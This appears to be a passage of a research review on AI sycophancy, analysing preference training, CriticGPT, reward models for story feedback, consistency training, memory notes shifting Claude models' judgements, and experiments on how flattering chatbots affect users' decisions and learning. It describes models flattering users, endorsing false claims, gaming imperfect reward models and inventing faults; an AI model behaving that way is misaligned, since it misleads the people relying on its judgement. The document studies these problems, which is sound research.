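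Over-optimisation of that kind exploits errors in the reward model, whereas the enlargement that Shapira and colleagues describe would happen even if the reward model reproduced its raters' judgements perfectly. The A/B results fit enlargement somewhat better than over-optimisation, because real users liked the new model, at least at first.

The episode therefore illustrates how a bias in the rewards can spread into a model's behaviour, and that the outcome depends on the balance between rewards. It can't confirm the theorems, because OpenAI changed several things at once and hasn't published the reward gaps, the weights of the signals or the rates of sycophancy before and after. The derivation from choices between pairs also doesn't directly apply, since a thumbs-up rates a single answer. Users were rating answers to their own prompts, as in Shapira and colleagues' conjecture about self-agreement,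 but there were no independent ratings to compare with theirs. To isolate the effect of users' ratings, OpenAI would have to train the same model twice, with and without them, and measure sycophancy at several points in each run.

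## Whether criticism can be trained in when it is rewarded

Rewarding criticism should produce critical models if the lean towards approval comes from the data or the starting model, but it should have little effect if preference training itself favours approval. Bhatia and colleagues increased models' opposition to many topics by swapping the labels on their training pairs, but arguing against a policy is different from finding faults in someone's work.

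### The argument that pairwise choices can't work

Cheng makes the main argument that the problem lies in preference training itself. Only one of its steps rests on direct evidence about raters:

| Step | Support |
|---|---|
| What makes an answer better depends on the user and on many considerations that affect one another | Argued |
| A choice between two answers loses most of this information | Argued |
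| Agreement goes with perceived quality, so it survives the loss | Partly shown, by studies of raters' choices |
| More comparisons can't separate agreement from quality | Argued |
| Errors are distinct and checkable, so prohibitions add up until only acceptable answers remain | Argued, with some results from training on bad examples |

The quality of an answer depends on context. A reward model can learn preferences that vary with context because its input includes the prompt as well as the answer, and because it is trained on many choices. A single choice carries at most one bit of information, but 100,000 choices can carry up to 100,000 bits.

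More data also helps with weak preferences. Suppose raters choose the correction in 55% of pairs where the user is wrong. A sample of 100 pairs has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, too wide to show which answer they prefer. With 10,000 pairs, the margin is about one point. Extra data wouldn't help if the raters preferred flattery, or if the reward model couldn't identify which users were mistaken. Those are serious obstacles, but better-informed raters and more capable reward models would reduce them, so they don't result from using pairwise choices.

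The claim that errors are distinct and checkable is true of only some errors. Whether an essay's introduction is too long depends on who is asking, unlike whether Paris is the capital of Germany. Cheng accepts that helpfulness, creativity and tone may be hard to define through prohibitions. The argument therefore applies much better to agreement with false claims than to praise for a weak poem.

Cheng also argues that each new prohibition can only shrink the set of permitted answers. That is true of a list of rules, but training changes how likely each answer is. Suppose a model responds to a weak essay with flattery 60% of the time, vague remarks 30% and useful criticism 10%. If training removes the flattery and leaves the other two in proportion, the model will be vague 75% of the time and useful 25%. The answer that replaces a forbidden one depends on the starting model, and it may be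 bland and useless even if it breaks no rules.

The results from training on bad examples are mixed. Cheng cites a method that only penalises wrong solutions and matches PPO on mathematics benchmarks, but mathematics is a favourable case because a program can check the answers. Cheng also cites negative preference optimisation, which trains only on unwanted answers. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) report in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* that they couldn't get it to work well on their benchmarks, even after much tuning.

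Cheng attributes Claude's lower sycophancy to Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of having a model judge answers against written principles. That method still involves choosing between two answers, although a model makes many of those choices. Sharma, Tong and colleagues, whom Cheng cites for the comparison, found that the Claude models they tested also adjusted their feedback to please users.

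### Training a model to find bugs

OpenAI rewarded fault-finding directly when it trained CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family, to review computer code (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*). The training used the kind of comparison that Cheng considers inadequate.

Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and described each one. They then compared four critiques of the altered code, three written by models and one made from their own descriptions. They rated each critique on whether it caught the bug, missed other serious problems, or contained invented bugs or trivial complaints, and on how helpful it was overall. A reward model learned to predict the overall rankings, and the critic was trained with PPO to maximize the reward model's score.

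CriticGPT caught far more of the inserted bugs than human reviewers did, although the reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each critique. Raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 63% of the time when the bugs had occurred naturally. McAleese and colleagues roughly estimate that ordinary ChatGPT training would have needed 30 times as much pretraining compute to catch as many inserted bugs.

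This is strong evidence that preference training can instil criticism. It also gives Cheng some support, because the method worked much better when there was a definite error to check. Raters agreed less about critiques of unaltered code, and critics trained only on those comparisons did much worse. So asking people what is wrong with an answer doesn't guarantee a clear training signal.

The price was false criticism. CriticGPT invented bugs and made trivial complaints much more often than people did, though less often than ChatGPT. The final version used a search that drew 28 candidate critiques and kept the one with the highest value of

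reward model's score + bonus × number of passages criticised

With a larger bonus, the critic caught more real bugs but also reported more spurious ones. The bonus made it readier to report problems without changing its ability to find them. In the terms used earlier for peer reviewers, the bonus raised the critic's approval threshold.

McAleese and colleagues compared CriticGPT, without the search, with a version of ChatGPT trained on a similar scale. On code with naturally occurring bugs, CriticGPT caught more of the bugs, and a larger share of its complaints were valid. A higher threshold for approving code would normally catch more bugs but also make a larger share of complaints invalid, so the training had probably made CriticGPT better at telling good code from bad.

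These tests used code with known bugs, so they don't show how often CriticGPT would approve of sound code. The closest evidence comes from ChatGPT training answers that a rater had called flawless. When CriticGPT claimed to find a problem in one, a second rater who saw the critique agreed in 24% of cases that the answer deserved a substantially lower rating. Without critiques, second raters marked down only 6% of flawless answers. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT had criticised, and its critiques may have persuaded some raters to mark answers down for faults that didn't matter. Even so, second raters didn't confirm a serious problem in about three-quarters of the criticised answers.

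OpenAI trained CriticGPT only on requests for a critique, so the results don't show that a general assistant would volunteer criticism. The company wanted it to help its raters. *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) reports that people who reviewed code with CriticGPT's help outperformed those without it 60% of the time. Contractors working with CriticGPT also made fewer false complaints than it did alone. Such help could reduce the lean toward approval at its source, since raters who see a mistake are less likely to reward an answer that endorses it.

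### Rewarding useful feedback on stories

A story's faults are partly a matter of taste, unlike bugs in code, which people can verify. In *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning*, Stahl, Ziegenbein and Wachsmuth (2026) rewarded feedback for three qualities: priority (it addresses the story's biggest problem), specificity (it wouldn't fit other stories) and actionability (following it would improve the story). They trained a separate reward model for each quality on human ratings of 1,920 pieces of feedback, and averaged the three scores. They left out a fourth rated quality, appropriate encouragement, because it could be assessed on only one of their three story collections.

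They then trained small open models with GRPO, which compared eight pieces of feedback on each story. Five people with writing or editing experience rated the results from 1 to 5:

| Source of feedback | Priority | Actionability | Overall constructiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B before this training | 4.23 | 3.70 | 3.55 |
| Gemma after training on all three rewards | 4.24 | 3.96 | 3.69 |
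| Gemma after training on actionability alone | 4.45 | 4.11 | 4.01 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.61 | 3.59 | 3.19 |

Training improved the feedback without any reward for encouragement, and a small model outscored a much larger commercial one. The biggest gain came from rewarding advice that authors could act on, which suggests people value criticism more when it includes next steps.

Rewarding the model for finding the biggest problem was less successful. Training with all three rewards raised the reward model's average score for priority from about 0.67 to 0.87 out of 1, but the human rating for priority barely moved, from 4.23 to 4.24. The model seems to have learned to write criticisms that score well on the reward model, without getting noticeably better at choosing which problem to criticize. The priority reward model was also the least accurate of the three, with a correlation of 0.54 with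 human ratings, compared with 0.87 for specificity.

The design may also have discouraged deserved approval. The prompt told models to say "The text is perfect as-is" if a story had no problems. That sentence fits any story and suggests no changes, so it counts as neither specific nor actionable. With one version of the prompt, a Qwen model's average specificity score rose from 0.29 to 0.997 on a collection where a quarter of the stories had no deliberately inserted faults. One plausible explanation is that Qwen often gave that approval before training and almost never afterwards. If so, it became less willing to approve any story, good or bad.

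The reward also lacked a component for accuracy, so a precise, practical complaint about a nonexistent fault could still score well. Stahl and colleagues point out that only 2.8% of their approach's feedback received the lowest overall rating, compared with 3.9% before training. This suggests that training didn't make very bad feedback more common, but the ratings may not reflect accuracy, since raters can like a suggestion that corrects a nonexistent fault.

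### Forbidding compliments

A simple rule can also reduce praise. Moonshot AI included one in the training of its 2025 model Kimi K2. For tasks without a checkable answer, such as creative writing, the model compared pairs of its own answers against written criteria, and the results served as rewards. One criterion favoured answers without unwarranted flattery. A stricter rule banned opening an answer with a compliment to the user or the question.

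The rule is a prohibition of the kind Cheng recommends, but it works through choices between pairs of answers. Asking what is wrong is therefore compatible with asking which answer is better, because a prohibition can be the basis for the choice.

A ban on opening compliments removes "Good question!" without requiring any judgement of whether the question was good. It therefore makes one form of praise rarer without making the remaining praise more accurate. The model could still flatter the user in its second sentence, or endorse a false claim without giving a compliment. The results Moonshot AI published with the model cover subjects such as coding, mathematics and safety, but not how much flattery the rules removed.

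Moonshot AI acknowledges that the rules also discourage disclaimers and hedging, so Kimi K2 may sound more certain than it should. This could suppress tentative criticism along with flattery, just as reward models that penalise doubt score gentle suggestions lower.

### Training a model to ignore the user's opinion

A developer can also reduce sycophancy without rewarding criticism. In consistency training, the model first answers a question on its own. The developer then adds an opinion to the prompt, such as "I like answer A", and trains the model to give the same answer as before. The target is neither positive nor negative, and the method doesn't require an automatic detector of agreement, as penalizing agreement does.

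Irpan and colleagues tested two versions at Google DeepMind. One trains the model to reproduce its original words, and the other trains its internal activations to stay close to what they were without the opinion. For comparison, they also used DPO, with the answer given without the opinion as the preferred one and the answer given with it as the rejected one. The table shows how often each model avoided a wrong answer that the user had suggested:

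| Model | Before | Same words | Same activations | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9% | 61.7% | 64.0% | 72.0% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4% | 80.0% | 82.4% | 71.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1% | 74.0% | 73.3% | 66.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8% | 79.5% | 80.1% | 72.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% | 89.2% | 86.7% | 73.0% |

Training on the original words helped every model. Gemini followed 10.8% of wrong suggestions, down from 14.0%, while its accuracy on the same exam without suggestions fell from 90.3% to 89.1%. Fresh target answers mattered a good deal. When they came from the older GPT-3.5 Turbo, Gemini's accuracy fell to 66.4% and it followed wrong suggestions more often than before.

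DPO is a direct test of rewarding independence through preference pairs. It worked best on the smallest model but nearly doubled Gemini's rate of following wrong suggestions, from 14% to 27%. One possible reason is that Gemini already ignored most suggestions, so its preferred and rejected answers may often have made the same choice and differed only in wording. A model learns little about sycophancy from such pairs. Gemini's result suggests that labelling the independent answer as preferred isn't always enough, but DPO's success on four other models is evidence that preference training can reduce agreement.

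The figures before training also bear on Cheng's prediction that more capable models will be less sycophantic. Gemini followed wrong suggestions much less than the smallest Gemma did, as predicted, but it could also answer many more of the questions correctly. But Gemma 3 27B followed slightly more wrong suggestions than Gemma 2 27B, even though it was more accurate on questions without suggestions.

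It isn't clear whether consistency training improved the models' judgement or just made them less willing to agree. The users in these tests suggested a wrong answer every time, in both training and evaluation. A model that had learned to avoid whatever the user suggested would also score well, and the exam without suggestions wouldn't reveal the problem. Bharadwaj and colleagues' attempt to repair reward models had the same weakness, because the agreeable answer lost in every pair they used. Adding cases in which the user is right would settle the question. If the model still agreed with those users as often as before, it would have become better at telling right suggestions from wrong ones.

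Applied to feedback, the method would train a model to comment on a user's essay as it would on a stranger's. That should remove the extra warmth models show when a user claims to be the author. It wouldn't correct a model that is too generous to everyone, like the models that overrated strangers' conference papers.

### Models that criticise too much

Models can become harsher without further training. In *The Memory Trap*, Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues (2026) gave five Claude models a memory tool for saving notes for later conversations. In some conversations, a user described a painful event and asked for kindness. In others, a user described harm, such as a failed exam, caused by feedback that had missed errors, and was frustrated at being reassured instead of corrected. Each model wrote notes, then judged unrelated work in a new conversation with those notes in its context.

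The notes shifted judgements in both directions. These are some of the larger and smaller effects:

| Earlier request | Later judgement | Model | Without notes | With notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kindness | Misses an error in the user's mathematics | Sonnet 4.6 | 22% | 29% |
| Kindness | Misses a fallacy in the user's argument | Fable 5 | 19% | 24% |
| Kindness | Prefers the user's poem, though it is the weaker one | Sonnet 5 | 53% | 84% |
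| Rigour | Prefers the user's poem when it is the stronger one | Opus 4.7 | 55% | 24% |
| Rigour | Claims a flaw in a sound argument | Fable 5 | At most 4% | 54% |

Across all five models, notes about kindness shifted judgements significantly in the user's favour in 14 of 20 comparisons. Notes about rigour shifted judgements against the user in all 15 comparisons on sound arguments, strong proofs and stronger poems. For example, Opus 4.7 called part of a business argument a straw man after reading a note about strict grading, but praised the same part without the note.

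Fable 5's results suggest that criticism is far easier to induce than approval. Kindness notes multiplied its odds of missing a fallacy by about 1.4, while rigour notes multiplied its odds of inventing a flaw by at least 28. But the rigour notes were also more forceful, since about 92% of them contained an explicit rule for evaluating the user's work, compared with 48% of the kindness notes. On the poems, the effects were similar in size. Kindness notes raised the preference for the user's weaker poem by 26 to 35 points, and rigour notes lowered Opus 4.7's preference for the stronger one by 31.

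The extra criticism didn't make Fable 5 a better judge overall. Without notes, it caught 81% of the fallacies and claimed flaws in at most 4% of the sound arguments, so it would judge at least 88% of an equal mix of the two correctly. With notes about rigour, it rejected more than half of the sound arguments, so it would judge at most 73% of that mix correctly even if it caught every fallacy. There were only 40 sound arguments, but the difference is large.

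A much higher threshold for approval would explain this, even if the models could still tell sound work from flawed work as well as before. Checking that would require knowing how many real flaws the models catch when given the same notes about rigour, but Liang and colleagues report only the effects of those notes on sound work and of the kindness notes on flawed work. Their results show that asking for rigour can produce plenty of criticism, but not that it makes the criticism more accurate.

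The size of the shift also depends on the model. GPT-5.6, which Liang and colleagues tested separately, became only slightly more critical after reading notes about rigour. But notes about kindness raised its preference for the user's weaker poem from 65% to 93%.

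## What the lean costs people who want honest criticism

A user who asks a model to check some work learns little from an approval that the model would have given to almost anything. Reviewers A and B from the peer review example tell sound papers from flawed ones equally well, but B approves more readily. If half of all papers are sound, Bayes' rule reduces to counting:

chance that an approved paper is sound = sound papers approved / all papers approved

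For A this is 45/65, or 69%, and for B it is 49/84, or 58%. For reviewer C, who can't tell the two kinds apart, it stays at 50%.

| Reviewer | Chance the paper is sound after approval | Chance it is flawed after criticism | Flawed papers criticised, out of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 69% | 86% | 30 |
| B | 58% | 94% | 15 |
| C | 50% | 50% | 8 |

Criticism from B is stronger evidence than criticism from A, but B criticizes too rarely to make up for its weak approvals. On average, A's verdict removes 0.21 bits of uncertainty and B's removes 0.12, where one bit would settle the question. B is as perceptive as A, but B's lower threshold for approval loses about 40% of the information that A's verdict provides.

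An author who mistakes B for A also becomes overconfident, taking the chance that an approved paper is sound to be 69% when it is 58%. An author who knows B's habits can correct that error but still can't tell which 35 of the 84 approved papers are flawed. Graded verdicts are easier to correct. If a reader knows that a model adds two points to every score, they can subtract them. But if the model gives every paper an 8, the reader can't recover a judgement from the scores.

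### Disputes with other people

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested what approval does to people's judgement of their own conduct. They ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being in a dispute in which Reddit users had judged them to be in the wrong, then read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, participants discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot that did one or the other. The table shows how much the endorsing replies changed answers on seven-point scales, compared with the critical ones:

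| Experiment | Belief in being "in the right" | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, warm or neutral style (804 people) | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined dispute, reply credited to a person or an AI (801) | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Real conflict, live chat (800) | +1.04 | −0.49 |

When participants wrote to the other person, 75% of those who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received endorsement. Yet participants rated the endorsing replies 9% to 15% higher in quality. They also trusted the endorsing model more, were 13% more willing to return to it, and often described it as fair or objective. A warm style did not significantly change how right they felt, so the content of the reply mattered more than its tone.

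These experiments had no neutral condition, so some of the difference may come from criticism making people more apologetic rather than from endorsement making them less so. In the live chats, nobody established who was at fault. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* includes a supplementary study of 1,099 people that compared a sycophantic chatbot with a neutral one. A single conversation with the sycophantic chatbot didn't make people blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. The measures differ, but the result suggests that part of the effect in the first set of experiments was a benefit of criticism, which people who hear only approval would still miss.

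### A contrary result on decisions

In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) found that people who leaned in opposite directions ended up closer together after taking advice from a sycophantic model. If approval entrenched their views, they should have ended up further apart. The study gave 1,500 people decisions drawn from 30 economic tasks, such as dividing money, forecasting share prices and updating a probability. Participants said which way they were leaning, and some then talked to a chatbot before deciding.

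The chatbot was sycophantic, offering 63% more arguments for the user's initial leaning than against it. But it still brought groups with opposite leanings closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations, and made answers to questions with a correct solution slightly more accurate. Of 249 experts surveyed, 82% had expected the groups to move apart.

Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that users expect a chatbot to favour their side and so discount its arguments, much as an author who knows B's habits discounts an approval. Two of their results fit this explanation. People who used AI less often, and so had less experience of its slant, converged less. A chatbot told to be more sycophantic than usual produced no significant convergence compared with no chatbot.

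The comparison was with no advice rather than candid advice, so sycophancy may still have made the chatbot less useful to participants. Since extra sycophancy reduced convergence, a more candid chatbot might have increased it. The tasks also let the chatbot contribute facts and arguments as well as its opinion of the user, whereas someone who asks only whether a poem is good gets little besides the verdict.

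### Learning and better work

Batista and Griffiths (2026) argue in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* that agreement can mislead even a perfectly rational user. They used a puzzle in which people saw 2, 4, 6 and tried to find the hidden rule, which was that all three numbers must be even. If a user guesses "even numbers that go up by two" and the chatbot offers 8, 10, 12 as another example, those numbers fit both the guess and the true rule.

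Suppose also that ten times as many sequences fit the true rule as fit the guess. A user who thinks the chatbot picked its example at random from all the sequences that fit the rule should multiply the odds of the guess by ten, because the example would have been ten times as likely if the guess were right. Two such examples raise the odds a hundredfold. But the chatbot chose them to match the guess, so they are not evidence for it.

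In the experiment, 557 people worked on the puzzle with GPT-5.1 under different instructions:

| How the chatbot chose its examples | People who found the rule |
|---|---|
| No special instructions | 5.9% |
| To fit the user's guess | 8.4% |
| No instructions on examples, but told to validate the user enthusiastically | 11.8% |
| To contradict the user's guess | 14.1% |
| From a fixed random list, whatever the guess | 29.5% |

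Users of the enthusiastic chatbot did no worse than users of the default one, so enthusiasm wasn't the main obstacle. Evidence that didn't depend on what the user believed helped most, working about twice as well as deliberate contradiction. The default chatbot raised people's confidence about as much as the one told to confirm their guesses.

Evidence from more realistic tasks is more limited. *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다* (Lee, 2026), a Korean article on people's choice of agreeable AI, describes an experiment by Hall and Hart in which 438 people discussed a relationship problem with a chatbot. People whose chatbot challenged them felt they had learned more and wrote longer, more developed replies, while those whose chatbot validated them enjoyed the conversation more and were keener to return. A popular chatbot with no special instructions had much the same effects as the validating one. But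 people can feel they have learned more without having done so, and those who were challenged may have written more only because they had to defend themselves.

In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) measured the quality of people's work directly. They compared four versions of GPT-5.4-mini: the default, a candid version told to put accuracy before agreement, and two sycophantic versions. In the writing study, 198 people drafted two emails, received feedback from one version and revised. On a scale from 0 to 5, emails improved by 0.34 points with the candid version, 0.29 with the default and 0.24 with the most sycophantic one.

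The versions didn't differ significantly after adjustment for the quality of the first drafts, but this is weak evidence that candour makes no difference. The 95% interval for the candid version's advantage over the default runs from −0.13 to +0.18 points, and the average improvement was only 0.30, so a benefit more than half that size remains possible. The emails were also easy, and a language model graded them. A harder task, such as revising a thesis chapter for human examiners, would be a better test of whether criticism improves work.

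### Ratings during use and ratings afterwards

In a separate study by Naveed and Fain, 200 people discussed public policies with one of the four versions. They rated the candid version 3.76 out of 5 for satisfaction and 3.73 for trust, compared with 4.41 and 4.26 for the default. Neither sycophantic version scored significantly higher than the default. Conlon and Schwardmann similarly found that users rated their extra-sycophantic chatbot slightly less useful and enjoyable than the ordinary one. A developer who follows such ratings would have a reason to avoid adding candour but little reason to add flattery, which could keep models about as approving as they are now.

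Ratings can change once people learn how the advice turned out. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, built chatbots that advise shoppers, who can't see all of a product's features. They trained one model on ratings given straight after the conversation, and another on ratings given after the shopper had learned whether the purchase met their needs. A language model simulated the shoppers, the outcomes and the ratings during training. The researchers then tested the two models on 200 real people:

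| | Model trained on immediate ratings | Model trained on later ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the conversation | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Rate of regret | 64% | 23% |

The models received nearly the same immediate ratings, although most buyers who used one of them regretted their purchases. Training on immediate ratings had encouraged false claims, for example that a television had the resolution the customer wanted. A shopper discovers that such a claim is false when the television arrives, but someone who receives undeserved praise for an essay may never find out.

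*Who's in Charge?* (2026) reports an analysis of more than 500,000 interactions with Claude that users had marked thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations in which Claude risked distorting a user's beliefs, values or actions received a higher share of thumbs up than average. The share was well below average when users seemed to have acted on Claude's advice or judgements, often with regret. But it was above average when users seemed to have adopted false beliefs, presumably because they didn't know the beliefs were false. Waiting before asking for a rating therefore helps only if the user discovers the mistake in the meantime.

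### Whether to give people the approval they like

People have good reasons to want warmth. Someone who brings a painful problem to a chatbot may want comfort more than an assessment, and an author can still learn what is wrong from softened criticism. In one study in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, 500 people tried sycophantic, neutral and challenging chatbots without knowing which was which, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. They mostly chose it because they felt it understood them best and was easy to talk to, not because they thought its advice was more useful. A developer who overrides that choice decides for adults what kind of conversation is good for them.

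The same research gives reasons to doubt that people would endorse the choice on reflection. A different group, asked in advance what they wanted from an adviser, valued emotional support and validation much less from an AI than from someone close to them. Over three weeks of conversations, users of the sycophantic chatbot also reported lower satisfaction with their real social lives than users of the neutral one, 5.51 compared with 5.70 out of 7. The effect is small, and they spent no less time with other people, but few would want this side effect of feeling understood. Training models to sound warmer can also make them less accurate, as Ibrahim and colleagues found.

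The shoppers' regret is the clearest evidence of a considered preference, because they changed their ratings after learning something relevant. None of the experiments on personal advice or writing included a comparable test. Researchers could show participants that the chatbot had also endorsed the other side of their dispute, then let them choose a chatbot again. If most still chose the sycophantic one, the case for overriding their preference would be much weaker.

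### What users can do

Asking for candour changes a model's behaviour. On one test, where 50% would indicate no lean, Naveed and Fain's candid version agreed with users' stated views 54.8% of the time, compared with 71.7% for the default. When a simulated user repeatedly argued for a different answer, usually a wrong one, the candid version's final accuracy was 81.9%, compared with 59.6% for the default, though a model that simply resisted changing its answers would also do well on that test. Lee cites a simulation at Georgia Tech in which an instruction not to simply agree cut delusion-affirming replies by 73.8%.

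Such an instruction can help even if it only raises the approval threshold. If it turned reviewer B into reviewer A, an approved paper would have a 69% chance of being sound instead of 58%. But it can also make the reviewer too harsh, as notes asking for rigour did with several Claude models. A reviewer as harsh as B is lenient would approve only 15 of the 50 sound papers and one of the flawed ones. An approved paper would then very likely be sound, but a criticised paper would still have a 42% chance of being sound. Users could check for this by also submitting work they know is good, though none of these studies tested this.

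Presenting the work as someone else's is another common suggestion. Naveed and Fain had models comment on arguments, mathematical solutions and poems with and without a statement from the user. The table shows how often the statement made the feedback more positive, leaving out ties:

| User's statement | Default version | Candid version |
|---|---|---|
| "I really like" the work | 94.7% | 65.2% |
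| "I wrote" it | 79.5% | 64.4% |
| "I did not write" it | 45.6% | 48.0% |
| "I really dislike" it | 2.2% | 7.1% |

A statement that made no difference would score about 50%. Denying authorship therefore has little more effect than not mentioning it, whereas claiming authorship attracts praise. Pretending to dislike the work produces harsher feedback almost every time, but the harshness comes from the user's stated opinion, so it is little help in judging the work. The figures count only how often the feedback changed, not by how much, and neutral feedback may itself be too generous.

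The wording of a question also affects how often models agree. In *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, Parikh (2026) asked 106 models yes-or-no questions about 20 personal decisions. Saying "I've settled on Luna" before asking whether Luna was the better name for a cat raised agreement by 24 points on average. Ending with "maybe?" drew 27 points more agreement than ending with "right?", so sounding unsure is a poor way to get disagreement. Naming both options in a neutral question lowered agreement from 48% to 31%. But Parikh asked about each option in turn, so a model that always picked one would agree half the time. The 31% therefore means that models often rejected both options, not that they became better judges.

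The best-supported advice is to keep one's own view out of the request. It fits the results on authorship, stated preferences and the number puzzle, but none of these studies tested whether it leads people to produce better work.

### What developers can ask raters

Developers could ask for separate ratings of accuracy and tone, so that a pleasant tone doesn't count as evidence of a correct answer. People can distinguish the two to some extent. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants rated chatbots designed to be high or low in sycophancy. The ratings of the two kinds differed by 2.17 standard deviations on uncritical agreement but only 0.46 on excitement.

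But it is easier to notice agreement than to judge whether it is deserved. Cheng and colleagues found that endorsement also increased trust in the model's capability, so users who like an answer may rate it as more accurate too. An independent rater with access to the facts would judge accuracy better, and the user could still rate the tone. None of these studies trained a model on ratings split this way, so the effect of the split on approval is untested.

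Later ratings have better evidence behind them, but only from tasks such as shopping, where a simulation can reveal whether the advice was right. Beyond those tasks, they reduced sycophancy modestly. On a standard test, the model that Liang and colleagues trained on later ratings scored 66.7% for sycophancy, compared with 68.5% before that training and 70.0% after training on immediate ratings. For feedback on users' own work, a developer might wait for an exam grade or a journal's decision, but such outcomes are slow and depend on much besides the feedback.

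Later ratings could also miss excessive criticism. In the shopping study, only people who bought something learned whether it met their needs. Similarly, an author who submits a flawed paper after false praise will probably hear about the flaws, but one who abandons a sound paper after false criticism may never learn that it was sound. Developers who relied on later ratings would need another way to catch excessive criticism, such as asking independent experts to assess a sample of the work users gave up on.
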